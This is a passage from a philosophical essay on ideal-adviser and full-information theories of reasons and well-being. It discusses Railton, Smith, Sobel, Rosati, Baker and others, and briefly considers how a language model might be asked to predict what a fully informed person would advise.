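The two formulations differ by only one asterisk, but that is enough for the advice model to give the right answer about the squash player. His calm self would want to shake hands, but would want the angry player to leave the court. The model also gives the right answer about Nate, who loves surprise parties. A fully informed Nate would get nothing out of the party, but he can still want the actual Nate to walk into the living room. The actual Nate will still be surprised as long as nobody tells him this.

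Overton rephrases the request for advice as asking what the better self would do if he were the actual person. Taken literally, this brings the fault back, since anyone with the squash player's temper and in his position would hit his opponent. The better self has to be clear-headed when he forms a wish about what the actual person should do in anger.

The advice model also blocks Plantinga's proof, which derived the judge's existence from a schema that defined truth by her verdicts. In that schema she judges whether p is true, and she answers for the world she lives in. The advice version has her answer for ours. Let w be the world in which we ask the question:

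$$p \text{ is true in } w \;\leftrightarrow\; \bigl(J \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} V(p \text{ is true in } w)\bigr)$$

Now let p be "there is a fully informed judge". If there were a judge, she would know that her own world contained one. But the schema uses her verdict on w, which has no judge, so she would say that p is false there. We can therefore no longer infer "there is a judge" from "she would judge that there is a judge". The old schema could be right only about claims whose truth wouldn't change if the judge came into existence. The new one avoids this limit because her existence changes what is true in her world but not what is true in w. For example, if we ask whether anybody in our world is wise enough to decide something without further advice, she can say no.

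This repair requires the judge to be able to think about w in particular. From her point of view, our world is one of countless ways things might have been. Dorothy Edgington proposed a similar repair to a different argument, about whether every truth could be known, and Timothy Williamson objected that a thinker in another world has no way to single out ours. A complete description would let her single it out, but a partial one fits many worlds. We can stipulate in a definition that she knows everything about w, but anyone who wants to predict her advice has to supply the description.

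### What the adviser takes as given

An adviser who advises people as they are still can't take all their desires as given. If she took the thirsty person's desire to drink what is in the glass as given, as she does the squash player's temper, she would recommend the bleach. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, proposes a rule for which desires the adviser should respect. A desire is motivated if it rests on another desire by way of reasoning, and unmotivated if it doesn't. Wanting to take the number 5 bus is motivated, because it rests on wanting to go to the beach and believing that the bus goes there. Wanting to be at the beach may be unmotivated. The adviser takes unmotivated desires as given, along with what the person is able to do, and revises the rest. So she keeps the thirst and drops the desire to drink from this glass, which depends on a false belief about its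 contents.

This works well for means and ends, but less well for the compulsive eater, whose craving doesn't rest on any other desire. The adviser can weigh the craving against whatever else the person wants, but she can't dismiss it. The rule also doesn't help her when a desire doesn't exist yet. Zhuang points out that some people would come to love music only after hearing it for the first time, and until then they have no desire for music that an adviser could take as given.

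Ignorance is harder for the advice model to handle than desire. An adviser who knows that the film starts at eight and that the walk takes twenty minutes would want the filmgoer to leave at 7:40. She has no need for him to look up the times first, which would only take him a minute. So the model doesn't restore his reason to check the times unless she also has to take his ignorance as given. Railton seems to assume that she does, since he remarks that A+, who needs no more information himself, might still want more if he were in the place of the less informed A.

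In a footnote, Smith separates questions that are easy to confuse here. What people have objective reason to do depends on what their acts would really bring about. We can also ask which act has the best expected result, given either the person's own expectations or the ones they would have if they took account of all the available evidence. With v(a, s) for the value of doing a in state s, and s* for the true state, an adviser could rank acts by either of these:

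$$v(a, s^*) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_s P(s)\,v(a,s)$$

In the imitation-learning task with four doors, an adviser who goes by the true state wants the student to open the good door, although the student can't tell it from the two poisoned ones. An adviser who goes by expected value gives each of those three doors −0.67 and the door with the code 1, so she wants the student to enter the code. If there is a note that identifies the good door, and reading it takes 0.1 points off the student's score, she wants the student to read it, whereas the first adviser sees no value in inquiry.

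But if P stands for the person's own probabilities, the bleach example is a problem again. The thirsty person is certain that the glass holds water, so drinking from it has the best expected result. It is probably best to base P on the available evidence, though someone then has to decide what counts as available. A faint smell of bleach presumably counts, but it is less clear whether a label on a bottle in the next room does.

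### Advice and the person's own motives

Smith, like Bernard Williams, wanted people's reasons to be connected to what could motivate them. Robert Johnson objected in 1997 that the advice model loses this connection. In a passage that Tubert quotes, Johnson says that the adviser's desires "are not desires to do anything". The angry squash player supposedly has a reason to leave the court, but he doesn't want to leave, and neither does the calm version of him, who has nothing to cool down from. Sobel made a related point about explanation. If a consideration gives someone a reason to act, it should at least be able to explain their acting, but on the advice model it might not be able to explain anything that either version does.

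People who don't share Smith's theory of reasons should still take this seriously, because anyone told what a wiser self would want for them can ask why they should care. Railton's partial answer is that people typically wonder whether something they want is really good for them because they feel they know too little or haven't thought clearly. Learning that they would still want it for themselves with full information and a clear head would presumably ease that worry.

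Tubert replies to Johnson and Sobel that the adviser starts from the person's unmotivated desires, so the person already has a motive. Someone who wants to reach the beach quickly may never think of the number 5 bus, but that desire could move them to take it. She turns this into the condition that a consideration gives a person a reason to do something only if, in some possible world, it moves them to do it in the same circumstances. The squash player can meet this condition if he has some wish not to hurt people and could act on it.

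The condition also has consequences that Tubert welcomes but others may not. Philip Pettit and Smith had argued that, on the advice model, a person can have reasons they are incapable of recognizing or responding to. Tubert answers that an adviser who takes the squash player's temper into account must take that incapacity into account too. Advising someone to act on a consideration that can't move them would be like telling a commuter to spread their wings and fly to work. But then the adviser wouldn't tell a man who can't care about his victim to stop for the victim's sake, which is a serious defect in a standard for moral questions. Kate Manne accepts a similar implication of her own theory, that a callous husband who beats his wife may have no reason to change. Hyun is glad to reject both the theory and the implication.

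The condition also seems to take away Nate's reason to go into the living room. The surprise party cannot both move him to go in and surprise him. A friend could hint that he might find something nice in there, but then the hint would move him rather than the party. So Tubert's way of restoring the link with motives gives up one of the cases that made the advice model attractive.

Steven Arkonovich argues that ideal-adviser theories are prone to an error closely related to the conditional fallacy. He thinks they can avoid it only by accepting the main idea behind their rivals, which derive a person's reasons from the person's own deliberation, and so they are not much of an improvement. Tubert's theory largely fits that description, since it relies mostly on what people could reach by sound deliberation from the desires they already have. She considers dropping the adviser but decides against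 it, because sometimes the problem is that the person can't deliberate soundly, and we can't sensibly ask what a sound deliberator would do while failing to deliberate soundly. We can ask what an adviser who deliberates soundly would tell that person to do. That is a good reason to keep the adviser, but it makes her more a way of organizing the question than a source of authority.

### Whether the adviser has to speak

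The adviser described so far has desires but doesn't communicate them. In Manne's theory, she is a flesh-and-blood person who reasons with the one she advises. Meeting anyone so rational depresses Mrs. Prideful and ruins her appetite. The objection fails against Railton's and Smith's theories because their advisers never meet anyone, so Mrs. Prideful stays cheerful and hungry, and the adviser wants her to have a snack.

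Hyun has a further argument about advice given in conversation. Ms. Introvert should phone her old friend because she is lonely. Once an adviser is talking to her, she is no longer lonely, so the adviser can't truthfully give loneliness as the reason to phone. A person can therefore have a reason to act that an adviser couldn't truthfully give her. A chatbot is always in this position because it advises people only through conversation. Someone who spends an hour asking it whether to phone a friend may want company less by the end.

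Shemmer argues that Railton's adviser, A+, can't remain silent either. Railton's formula concerns what A+ would want A to *want*, and people don't acquire new desires out of nowhere. Suppose A is about to drink bitter lemonade, thinking it is gin. On the simplest reading, A+ wants A to stop wanting the drink. But without new information, A's desire would change inexplicably, and Shemmer thinks it unreasonable to wish that on anyone except in an emergency. A+ could instead imagine that A knows everything A+ knows, but then A+ would be advising someone just like himself. Or A+ could imagine that A learns of his wish and goes along with it, but then nothing constrains what A+ may wish for. If A+ has had a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, he may want A to convert too.

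Shemmer's own reading adds the missing constraint that A+ may want A to have a desire only if it would be rational for A to adopt it on learning that A+ wanted this. That requires a justification that A, or someone A has good reason to trust, could understand. Requiring A+ to be benevolent would be simpler but circular. Smith's adviser has desires about what A does rather than what A wants, so he avoids the sudden leap in desire, but he still needs a standard for what to want on A's behalf.

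Advice not to drink petrol passes Shemmer's test because the person wants to stay alive and anyone can check what is in the glass. Advice to try vanilla ice cream fails it if the person has only ever had chocolate, while A+ has tasted both and prefers vanilla. Tasting vanilla caused A+ to prefer it, but gave him no justification he could pass on to someone with no desire that vanilla would serve. Shemmer also describes a man who wants to see the latest Bond film. His fully informed self has seen it and hated it, and the man goes and hates it too. Most of us would say that a good drama would have been better for him. But he wanted a good action film, and this was one, so nothing he could have learned beforehand would have justified a change of mind. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either this analysis of well-being or our intuitions about such cases.

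The film example seems too strict as an account of taking advice. If a friend has recommended twenty films and you enjoyed eighteen of them, often to your surprise, you have good evidence for trusting the next recommendation. Shemmer answers that this relies on a standing desire for enjoyment, and that a theory that explains enjoyment and well-being by people's desires can't take enjoyment for granted. That is a fair objection to a definition of well-being. It has much less force against someone who treats the adviser's verdict as evidence, because that person needs a track record, although no fully informed adviser has one.

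The requirement that people be able to see the justification for advice also rules out some of the advice they most need. In Shemmer's last example, a bigot's fully informed self has come to respect gay people after two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man. He believes that the actual man's prejudices are keeping him from a happier life. The actual man would conclude only that his counterpart had lost his mind. He has no grounds for accepting the advice, so A+ can't reasonably want him to change, and the theory doesn't count the change as good for him.

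### An adviser who pities us

Sobel raised a different worry in 1994. Someone who has been fully informed might regard a life as limited as ours the way many of us regard a future with severe brain damage. Some people would rather die than live like that, and she might likewise want the actual person dead, even if that person's life is going well by any ordinary standard.

Defenders can reply that the judge should set her own life aside. Railton asks A+ what he would want if he were in A's circumstances, and A does not miss abilities he never had. But Railton admits that A+ may find it psychologically impossible to set aside the desires he has as A+. He compares this to a measuring instrument that disturbs what it measures, and says we need a "perturbation theory" to allow for the effect. It is hard to see how anyone could correct for disappointment this great without already knowing what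 the judge's verdict would be without it.

We could ask the adviser only to rank the options the person actually has. If her disappointment lowers her view of all of them equally, the order stays the same. This works for most questions, but not when death is a possible outcome. Suppose someone's present life is worth 3 to them and death counts as 0. An operation offers an even chance of a life worth 5 or death, so its expected value is 2.5, and they should decline. An adviser who marks every limited life down by 8 but leaves death at 0 puts their present life at −5 and a successful operation at −3. For her, the operation has an expected value of −1.5, so she wants them to have it. Her advice about medical risks can be badly wrong even if she doesn't wish anyone dead.

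### Advice that makes too many allowances

An adviser could also go wrong by being too understanding, which Southwood calls the concessional fallacy. A theory commits this fallacy when it gives wrong verdicts about us because it makes the hypothetical situation too similar to ours, and so takes our faults as given.

Southwood raises the problem for his own view, on which right and wrong depend on what we would agree to if we deliberated perfectly. An advice version seems at first to make no sense, because agreeing is a kind of deciding, and the perfect deliberators can't decide how other people will live. He replies that they can decide conditionally, as people can decide on Friday to take some ibuprofen if they drink too much on Saturday. The deliberators can agree on how to live if they have our characters and circumstances. In that case they would be bad at deliberating, so they would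 not require themselves to settle every conflict by long and flawless debate.

Suppose that affluent people ought to give 10% of their income to those in dire need, and that virtually none of them do. The deliberators know this, and it would be odd for them to agree to a principle they knew they wouldn't follow, so they might settle for a lower figure, such as 2%. On this theory, we would then need to give only 2%, and our failure to give 10% would have lowered what we owe.

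Southwood answers by distinguishing the claim that we won't give n% from the claim that we wouldn't give it even if we had agreed to live by a principle requiring it. Only the second claim, if true, would make the agreement pointless. Most of us couldn't bowl a cricket ball at 160 kilometres an hour even if we agreed to, but we have no obligation to do that. Giving money is different, and Southwood compares it to reading the complete works of Alain Robbe-Grillet, whose novels he finds insufferably dull. He is extremely unlikely to read them. But if he and others had decided together to live by a principle requiring it, and had taken that principle to heart, he would be disposed to try and might well succeed.

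This is a good answer to the claim that unwillingness lowers our obligations. It is less convincing about weakness, which falls between unwillingness and inability. Many people sincerely accept that they should give more, intend to do it next month, and never do. Someone can be disposed to try and still reliably fail, and the deliberators would know that too.

Southwood thinks that a single ideal adviser escapes this version of the fallacy. It is odd to agree to do something you know you won't do, but not to want someone else to do something they won't do. The adviser can therefore want an affluent person to give n%, however unlikely that is. She may also have a view about what they should do if they refuse. Southwood allows for this with conditional principles, such as "give n − m% if you don't give n%" and "apologise if you shout at your spouse". These principles explain why someone who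 gives 2% does better than someone who gives nothing, without implying that 2% is enough. They also mean that a single recommendation may leave something out, because we may need to know both what a person should do and what they should do if they won't do that.

### One question in two wordings

Suppose Dana works at a water treatment plant and suspects her supervisor of falsifying safety readings. Someone describes the situation to a language model and asks either "What would a fully informed person do here?" or "What would a fully informed person want Dana to do?" The two questions set the model different prediction targets, though both sound like requests for wise advice about Dana's problem.

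A fully informed person in Dana's place would already know whether the supervisor was guilty. If he was, she would know which readings were false and which inspector would act on them, and she would go to that inspector immediately. If he wasn't, she would get on with her work. She would never compare the readings with the original instrument logs, because she would already know what the logs contained. A well-calibrated prediction of what this informed person would do might therefore give a 70% chance to reporting, 30% to doing nothing, and none to checking. But if Dana went to the inspector with only a suspicion, she might be unable to answer his first question and might ruin an innocent man's career.

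A fully informed person who took Dana's ignorance as given would probably want her to compare the readings with the logs, keep copies, and say nothing to the supervisor yet. So the second wording must still specify whether the judge takes the person's ignorance as given. Otherwise, "want this person to do" could mean reporting a supervisor at once simply because he is guilty.

It also needs facts about Dana that make no difference to what the fully informed person would do in her place. If she loses her temper when people lie to her, she should stay out of the supervisor's office. If she tends to put things off, a rough report this week may be better than a thorough one that she never files. Her reasons for hesitating matter as well. She may fear for her job or simply not want the trouble, and an adviser who treated both as fixed would excuse too much. If Dana will read the answer, the adviser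 must also consider its effect on her, since a suggestion that she investigate may lead her to treat every odd figure as evidence of guilt.

If the prompt leaves these facts out, the most that a model can predict is an average over the people who might be in that situation. With x for the situation described and d for the missing description of the person, the chance that a fully informed person would want act X is:

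$$P(X \mid x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\,P(X \mid x, d)$$

The act with the highest average may suit most people who suspect their supervisors but be wrong for Dana. To address this, the model could ask her, for example, whether she has looked at the logs yet. Her answer would help predict what a fully informed person would want her to do, but not what that person would do in her place, so asking would not help a model trained only to predict the latter.

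## The objection that no one person could be fully informed

To advise Dana well, a fully informed person would need the facts about the safety readings, the inspector and Dana's temper. One person could know all of that. Railton's A+ has a much larger task, because Railton's account covers a person's good as a whole. A+ must also compare the lives that the person might lead, such as living in a monastery, working in politics or raising five children.

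Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could be in a position to make such comparisons. Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion a year later in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. According to Shemmer's summary of both arguments, a judge who is fully informed about an event must know how people with quite different lives would experience it, which means experiencing it as they would. To decide which way of experiencing it is best, she would have to occupy all those points of view at once, but some of them exclude others. Shemmer thinks this argument succeeds against Railton's formula as it stands.

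### Living a life in order to judge it

Sobel doubted that reading a complete report on each life would fully inform the judge, because some experiences teach people things that no description conveys. Someone can read everything written about parenthood and still be surprised by how it feels. If the judge has to know what a life is like for the person living it, it seems she has to live it herself.

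Anton Tupa rejects this step in a 2006 doctoral thesis defending a desire-based theory of well-being. Tupa thinks the judge can assess a life without taking up its point of view, since true statements can give her all the knowledge she needs. In Tupa's view, knowing what an experience is like isn't evaluative in any important sense. This reply is better than it may seem, because one of the true statements about licorice ice cream might be that you would enjoy it more than peach. If you knew that, you could order without having tasted either.

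Such a statement is harder to use when it is about a whole life. Suppose someone truthfully tells a political activist that after ten years in a monastery she would be content and would look back on her activism as vanity. She will want to know whether to be guided by a contentment that depends on her coming to think that way, and she can't learn this from more reports of the same kind.

In what Sobel called the serial version, the judge lives the lives one after another and keeps her memories. Campbell's *Phenomenal Well-Being* (2006) gives an example of what goes wrong. If every life open to the person includes 1963, the news of John F. Kennedy's assassination will shock the judge only in the first life she tries, even though someone actually living the fifth life would be hearing it for the first time.

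The same goes for anything that depends on innocence or on having known nothing else, such as a first love, or contentment in a village one has never thought of leaving. A judge who remembers forty other lives can do everything the villager does, but her memories will keep her from experiencing it as the villager does, so her opinion will be about a different life.

In what Sobel called the amnesia version, the judge forgets everything before each life, so the news from Dallas shocks her every time. She recovers all her memories at the end. Campbell compares this to dreaming, where the dreamer takes the dream for reality while it lasts, then wakes, remembers it vividly and can tell it apart from her waking life.

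But she still has to reach a verdict when she wakes. Suppose that in one life she was devout and thought unbelievers led empty lives. In another she was an unbeliever and thought prayer a waste of the only time she would ever have. She now remembers both lives perfectly, including what she thought in each about the other, but she can't tell from her memories which opinion to trust.

Defenders can dismiss some of the worries about this judge. Sobel suggested, for example, that she might go mad, and they can stipulate that she doesn't. They can't so easily stipulate how she weighs her devout memories against her unbelieving ones, because that comes close to stipulating the verdict. Suppose that, from the devout standpoint, the devout life scores 9 and the unbelieving life 3. From the unbelieving standpoint, the devout life scores 4 and the unbelieving life 7. If the judge gives the devout standpoint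 a weight of w and the unbelieving one a weight of 1 − w, the two lives score:

$$\text{devout: } 9w + 4(1-w) = 4 + 5w \qquad \text{unbelieving: } 3w + 7(1-w) = 7 - 4w$$

The devout life wins if w is greater than one third, so it wins if both standpoints have equal weight. Now suppose the person could lead three slightly different unbelieving lives and only one devout life. If each life has equal weight, w falls to one quarter and the unbelieving lives win, although nothing about any of the lives has changed. The standpoints could instead vote or bargain, as in some proposals for a specified procedure, but then the result depends on the voting or bargaining rules as well as on what the judge knows.

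A similar conflict arises before the judge has lived any lives, because we have to decide which version of a person to inform. Sobel called this the problem of too many voices. Campbell illustrates it with a 50-year-old woman called Susan. We could inform Susan as she was at 5, as she was at 20 or as she is today. She may be best qualified at the end of her life, but her remaining years could go in countless ways, so there are countless older Susans we might consult. Giving all these versions of Susan the same information would not necessarily make them agree, because they differ in what they have come to care about as well as in which facts they know.

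### A question on which the voices agree

Campbell's own solution is to make the judge's task easier by asking only how satisfying each life feels. He is interested in what he calls phenomenal well-being, which is how good a life is as an experience for the person who has it. His judge, B+, is an improved version of a person B. She lives each of B's possible lives under amnesia, as many times as she likes, and compares them two at a time. In each comparison, a life gets two points if she finds it more satisfying than the other, one if she can't tell, and none if she finds it less satisfying.

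Campbell needs the points because "I can't tell" doesn't mean "equal". B+ might be unable to tell whether life X is more satisfying than Y, or Y more satisfying than Z, and still be sure that X is more satisfying than Z. X then scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1. If every life has a definite level of satisfaction, and B+ overlooks only differences below some fixed size, a more satisfying life can never score lower than a less satisfying one.

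Campbell argues that anyone who had these experiences would rank them in roughly the same way, because the satisfaction is part of the experience. If we all enjoyed strawberry ice cream intensely and chocolate only moderately, in exactly the same way, we would all say strawberry tasted better. So for ranking these experiences, it doesn't matter which Susan we inform.

This is a good reply about satisfaction, but it doesn't rescue Railton's theory. Campbell points out that B+ may not want B to have the most satisfying life. B might be most satisfied as a serial killer, and Campbell hopes that most of us, once informed, wouldn't want such a life for ourselves. He also concedes in a footnote that if lives have no definite level of satisfaction, his own account faces the problem of too many voices too, and he knows of no adequate solution.

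The points wouldn't help in that case. Suppose that different memories sway B+ in each comparison, so that she prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Each life scores 2, the same as if she couldn't tell any of them apart. Comparing lives in pairs works well when a judge can't always tell lives apart, but it can hide that she is using conflicting standards.

### A judge with no character of her own

Rosati argued that the trouble starts earlier, when the judge tries to take in what the lives are like. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains this by contrasting the choice between two lives with the choice between licorice and peach ice cream, which may seem no different in principle. Eating the licorice leaves you with the same tastes you would have had if you had chosen the peach. But if someone must choose between living with close sympathy for the people around her and living in determined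 insensitivity to them, her choice will either develop some of her sensibilities or stifle them.

Most people could fully appreciate either of these lives only if they were already a certain sort of person. To appreciate both, the judge would have to be so changeable that she had no independent personality on which to base a preference between them. Norlin isn't convinced that this makes such a judge impossible. He thinks Rosati can ultimately only insist that trying to imagine such a person leads to vexing problems.

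That seems right, since a good novelist can imagine the lives of both a saint and a bully from the inside and still prefer the saint. Rosati could answer that the novelist keeps a distance from the bully, because she sees his cruelty as cruelty and he doesn't. A judge who kept the same distance would be less than fully informed about the bully's life, and one who gave it up would have nothing left to judge with. Many judges are possible between these extremes, each keeping a different amount of her original character.

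Campbell considers a related case, also adapted from Rosati, in which an obtuse man becomes the judge. He absorbs each life fully while living it, but whenever he wakes up he is obtuse again and fails to appreciate what he remembers. Campbell answers that living so many other lives would gradually make him less obtuse, since his obtuseness presumably comes from an inability to imagine other people's viewpoints vividly. If so, the man who gives the verdict is no longer obtuse, and the original man may wonder why he should accept it.

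In her other argument, Rosati grants that a fully informed adviser is possible and asks whether the adviser's verdict has any authority for the person she advises. Norlin describes a person who freely points out her friends' faults and failures. To understand how much discomfort this causes, the adviser has to empathize with the friends. If the person herself has no such empathy, the adviser's wish that she keep quiet may not move her. She may feel no more bound by it than someone who hates chocolate would feel bound to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate wants her to.

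Rosati assumes here that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. As Shemmer reports, Rosati requires that the actual person would care that her informed self would want something for her. A person might not care, because she might say that the informed self is "not really her". Rosati doesn't insist that the two be the same person in the ordinary sense. She allows that we can give the informed standpoint authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made us look for it. Rosati also worries that informing someone this thoroughly changes her personality in so many ways that we can't be sure it hasn't given her repugnant traits.

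Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what such an adviser wanted for them. They probably would in some cases and not in others. Someone about to drink bleach would be glad to hear from an informed self, however strange that self had become, because both want the drinker to live. The activist might reasonably ignore a future self who recommends the monastery for reasons that appeal only to people who have already lived in one.

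Beaulieu (1997), in *The Normative Authority of Our Fully Informed Judgments*, defends the full-information account against another of Rosati's complaints. Rosati had argued that the account can't properly deal with questions about what kind of person to be, because it identifies a person with her current motives, and her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are among her motives. For example, the woman who points out her friends' faults may wish she were kinder, which gives her a reason of her own to listen to an adviser with more empathy than she has. This reply doesn't help with somebody who has no wish to be kinder.

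Beaulieu also argues that a judge with a good enough memory can appreciate different viewpoints without occupying them all at once. This effectively answers the argument as Shemmer summarizes it. Nobody can be a believer and an unbeliever at the same time, but many people have been one and then the other, and they can compare the two. However, memory doesn't settle the result of that comparison, because people convert in both directions. Someone who found religion at forty and someone who lost it at forty may both remember the two outlooks well, yet recommend opposite lives.

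Don Loeb, who also criticized full-information accounts in 1995, thought that they face a dilemma. *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes for a philosophy course, explains the dilemma with two principles. The internalist principle is that how well things go for a person depends substantially on what that person desires. The epistemic principle is that how well things go for a person depends substantially on how much they know and how well they can integrate what they know.

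Brandt's theory satisfies the internalist principle, because it depends on how I myself would respond to more information. But it includes only information that the science of my time makes available and that I could absorb, and facts beyond that might matter greatly to my good. Railton's theory satisfies the epistemic principle, because A+ can absorb everything, but then his desires count instead of mine. Since both principles are worded in terms of a substantial degree, a judge somewhere between these two might satisfy both reasonably well. But somebody would have to decide how much to improve her, and different amounts of improvement may lead to different verdicts.

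### The same facts in different words

A judge can also be hard to specify when her character stays the same. Brandt wanted people to confront the relevant facts in an "ideally vivid" way. J. David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts can be presented in different media and words, which may move a person differently, and that no single presentation is the ideally vivid one. For example, a patient might learn about an operation from a table of survival rates, a surgeon's sketch or a film of the operation. "Nine patients in ten survive" and "one patient in ten dies" give the same information, but a patient who would agree to the operation after reading the first might hesitate after reading the second.

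Velleman added that no actual person is capable of knowing everything. We would have to change someone's psychology considerably to make it possible, and "there may be many different alterations that would do the trick" (quoted by Campbell). If the altered versions of the person disagree about an act, then on Lewis's account of counterfactuals the informed person has no verdict on it. We could select one alteration, but Campbell warns that this choice might be arbitrary, or that we might make it because we liked the result.

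Loeb raised a similar problem about repetition. Hearing a fact again and again can leave a person bored, bitter or indifferent. Brandt's procedure allows for repetition, so someone has to decide when the person has heard enough. Someone also has to decide the order of the facts, and ten facts can be arranged in more than three and a half million ways. Railton could only hope that the order would make no difference in the end.

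Careful testing can remove some of this variation. In his 2009 article defending informed desires, Sobel describes how to find out which flavor of ice cream a person likes best. The person cleanses their palate between flavors and is equally hungry for each one. The testers also vary the order, so that lingering toothpaste doesn't always affect the same flavor. Campbell's amnesia deals with repetition similarly, since B+ can't grow tired of a life she doesn't remember living.

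These precautions work if the person has a stable preference that order and repetition merely disturb. That is a safe assumption about ice cream, but less so about religion. Suppose that someone would become a lifelong believer if she read a sacred text before a critical history of it, and a lifelong skeptic if she read the history first. If we try both orders equally often, she will become a believer half the time. That forecast is accurate, but it doesn't tell us what she would believe if fully informed, because she knows the same things in both cases.

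A developer could still have a model predict that 50%. It would be a definite target, but only because the developer had chosen to try the two orders equally often. If the history came first in nine cases out of ten, the correct prediction would be 10%.

### A judge who knows what she will decide

Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, has a different reason for thinking that a perfectly rational and omniscient agent is impossible. She would already know what she was going to do. Tomis Kapitan had used a similar argument against the idea of an omniscient and omnipotent God. Both start from the thought that if you already know you will take the train, it makes no sense to deliberate about whether to take it. After some refinement, Baker's argument has three premises:

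1. If an agent is certain that she will do something, and her certainty doesn't come from her own deliberation, she can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent can deliberate about at least some possible action.
3. An omniscient agent is certain of everything she will do, and her certainty doesn't come from her own deliberation.

It follows that nobody can be both perfectly rational and omniscient. The qualification about deliberation excludes the common, harmless case in which people know what they will do because they have decided to do it. An omniscient agent would also know what she was going to do from the laws of nature, the state of her brain and the later effects of her action. Baker specifies certainty because ordinary foreknowledge leaves some room for deliberation. A writer who knows from experience that he won't finish a paper without a deadline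 can still deliberate about finishing it, since he might find the willpower this time. The omniscient agent knows that she is never wrong, so she can't hope for an exception.

David Hunt had objected that this kind of argument confuses what will happen with what must happen. I may be right that I will sign a letter tomorrow and still be free not to sign it, so I needn't reason as if I had no choice. Baker accepts this about ordinary people but argues that the omniscient agent would have no choice. Let p be the statement that she signs the letter, and let $\Box_0$ mean "from now on, it is unavoidable for her that". Here is an outline of Baker's derivation.

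1. Suppose that p is true. Signing is an intentional act, so she decides to sign. Because she is omniscient, she believes that she will sign, and she also believes that she will sign only if she decides to.
2. She can't give up these beliefs. They are certain, they rest on evidence that doesn't come from her own deliberation, and nobody can change a belief just by choosing to.
3. A perfectly rational agent can't hold these beliefs and decide not to sign. So it is unavoidable for her that she doesn't decide against signing.
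4. If she can't decide against signing, she could fail to sign only by luck. But we supposed that she does sign, so no such luck occurs.

Therefore:

$$p \rightarrow \Box_0\, p$$

She can't avoid doing whatever she is going to do. One might object to the third step that deciding against signing would be irrational for her but still possible. Baker replies that people become incoherent through bad habits, bias, panic or wishful thinking, not at will, and a perfectly rational agent has none of these.

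The second premise of the main argument is easier to resist. In a 2004 essay, Railton argued that conscious deliberation is a failsafe that corrects our unreflective responses when they go wrong. An agent who never goes wrong would not need it. Baker answers that a perfectly rational agent must at least be *able* to deliberate, and that some theories require her to actually do so. In Michael Smith's theory, a person's basic desires are rational if they would survive well-informed critical reflection. Such reflection means asking whether to be moved by a desire, but an omniscient agent already knows whether she will be. Baker concedes that Brandt's theory might avoid this problem, since it only requires that desires survive exposure to the facts. But then information merely causes desires to change, and it is hard to see why that should count as a rational improvement.

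Another response is to let the judge set aside what she knows about her own choices while she deliberates, much as teachers mark an essay without thinking about the student's taste in music. Baker replies that ignoring information makes sense when it is irrelevant or likely to mislead, but that this requires a standard of correctness independent of the judge. An archer may aim to one side of the bull's-eye to allow for the wind, but this would make no sense if the bull's-eye were defined as wherever a perfectly straight shot lands.

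If she instead made her plans while still ignorant and became omniscient afterwards, her decisions wouldn't be informed, and her new knowledge would keep her from changing her mind.

The advice model seems more promising, because an adviser could know everything about the person she advises without knowing her own future choices. Baker objects that in Smith's theory the adviser is an improved version of that same person. To know which act is best, she must know what would happen if the person did various things, including becoming ideal. If she knows what the person would do after becoming ideal, she knows what she herself would do.

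Baker illustrates the problem with leaving this out through an example in which the only way to defeat an army of baby-torturing demons is to drink a potion that makes the drinker ideal. The adviser doesn't know whether her ideal self would fight the demons or join them, so she can't say whether the person should drink it. This is a counterexample to a definition of what people ought to do, but it gives much less reason to distrust her advice on other subjects, since people seldom have the option of becoming ideal.

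We might give up on perfection and look for the best possible judge. Baker doesn't object to this in principle, but sees at least three candidates. One doesn't know her own future actions, one can't control her motives by deliberating, and one deliberates despite what she knows and is therefore a little incoherent. They may give conflicting advice, and there is no obvious way to compare their failings. The first judge's ignorance looks like the mildest failing, but her actions follow from the laws of nature and the state of her brain, so she must also be ignorant of some of those facts or fail to draw an obvious conclusion from them.

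Baker aims the argument at theories that explain all reasons for action in terms of an ideal agent. He takes no position on theories with a narrower subject, such as Firth's theory of rightness and Railton's theory of a person's good. Defenders of these narrower theories can appeal to reasons that don't come from the judge, so they may be able to explain why the judge should set aside what she knows about herself.

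Firth's observer seems fairly safe for another reason. She knows all the non-ethical facts, which presumably include how she will react to each act. But Firth asks how she would react, not what she would decide to do, and a person can be certain that a film will make her cry and still cry when she sees it. Railton's A+ is in a similar position if he simply finds himself wanting something for A, but Baker's problem may return if he has to deliberate about what to want.

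### From whole lives to single acts

Of these arguments, only Baker's would rule out a kind of judge entirely. If its premises are true, no perfectly rational agent can know all her own future choices. Sobel's serial version shows that one way of becoming informed doesn't work. The rest of what Sobel, Rosati, Velleman and Loeb argued is best read as showing that many different judges fit the description and may disagree.

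The judges' verdict on a question is determinate if they all give the same answer to it, even if they disagree about other questions. Suppose that the person who could be devout or unbelieving could also spend her life in untreated addiction, and that this life scores 1 from both standpoints. The devout life never scores below 4, and the unbelieving life never scores below 3. So she should avoid addiction whatever the value of w, even if nothing settles which of the other two lives is better. A theory of well-being can leave some close comparisons open, just as the word "bald" has borderline cases.

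Many single acts are much easier to judge than whole lives. To advise the person holding the bleach, the judge needs to know what is in the glass and that the person wants to live. She doesn't have to live any other lives or acquire a new character. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. He thinks Rosati might accept an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing, or something similar. Rosati writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Mark Murphy similarly remarked in 1999 that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms.

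A more modest condition would require the judge to know only some of the facts, and the natural choice is the relevant ones. Baker notes that this answer would be circular for Smith, who explains reasons by the judge's choices and so can't use reasons to decide which facts she should have. Someone who treats her verdict as evidence avoids this problem, because they can rely on ordinary judgments of relevance, as a doctor does when deciding what to tell a patient before an operation.

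However, judging a single act can be as hard as judging a whole life. Someone's informed opinion of entering a monastery or having a child, for example, may depend on who they would become by doing it, so Sobel's and Rosati's difficulties apply in full.

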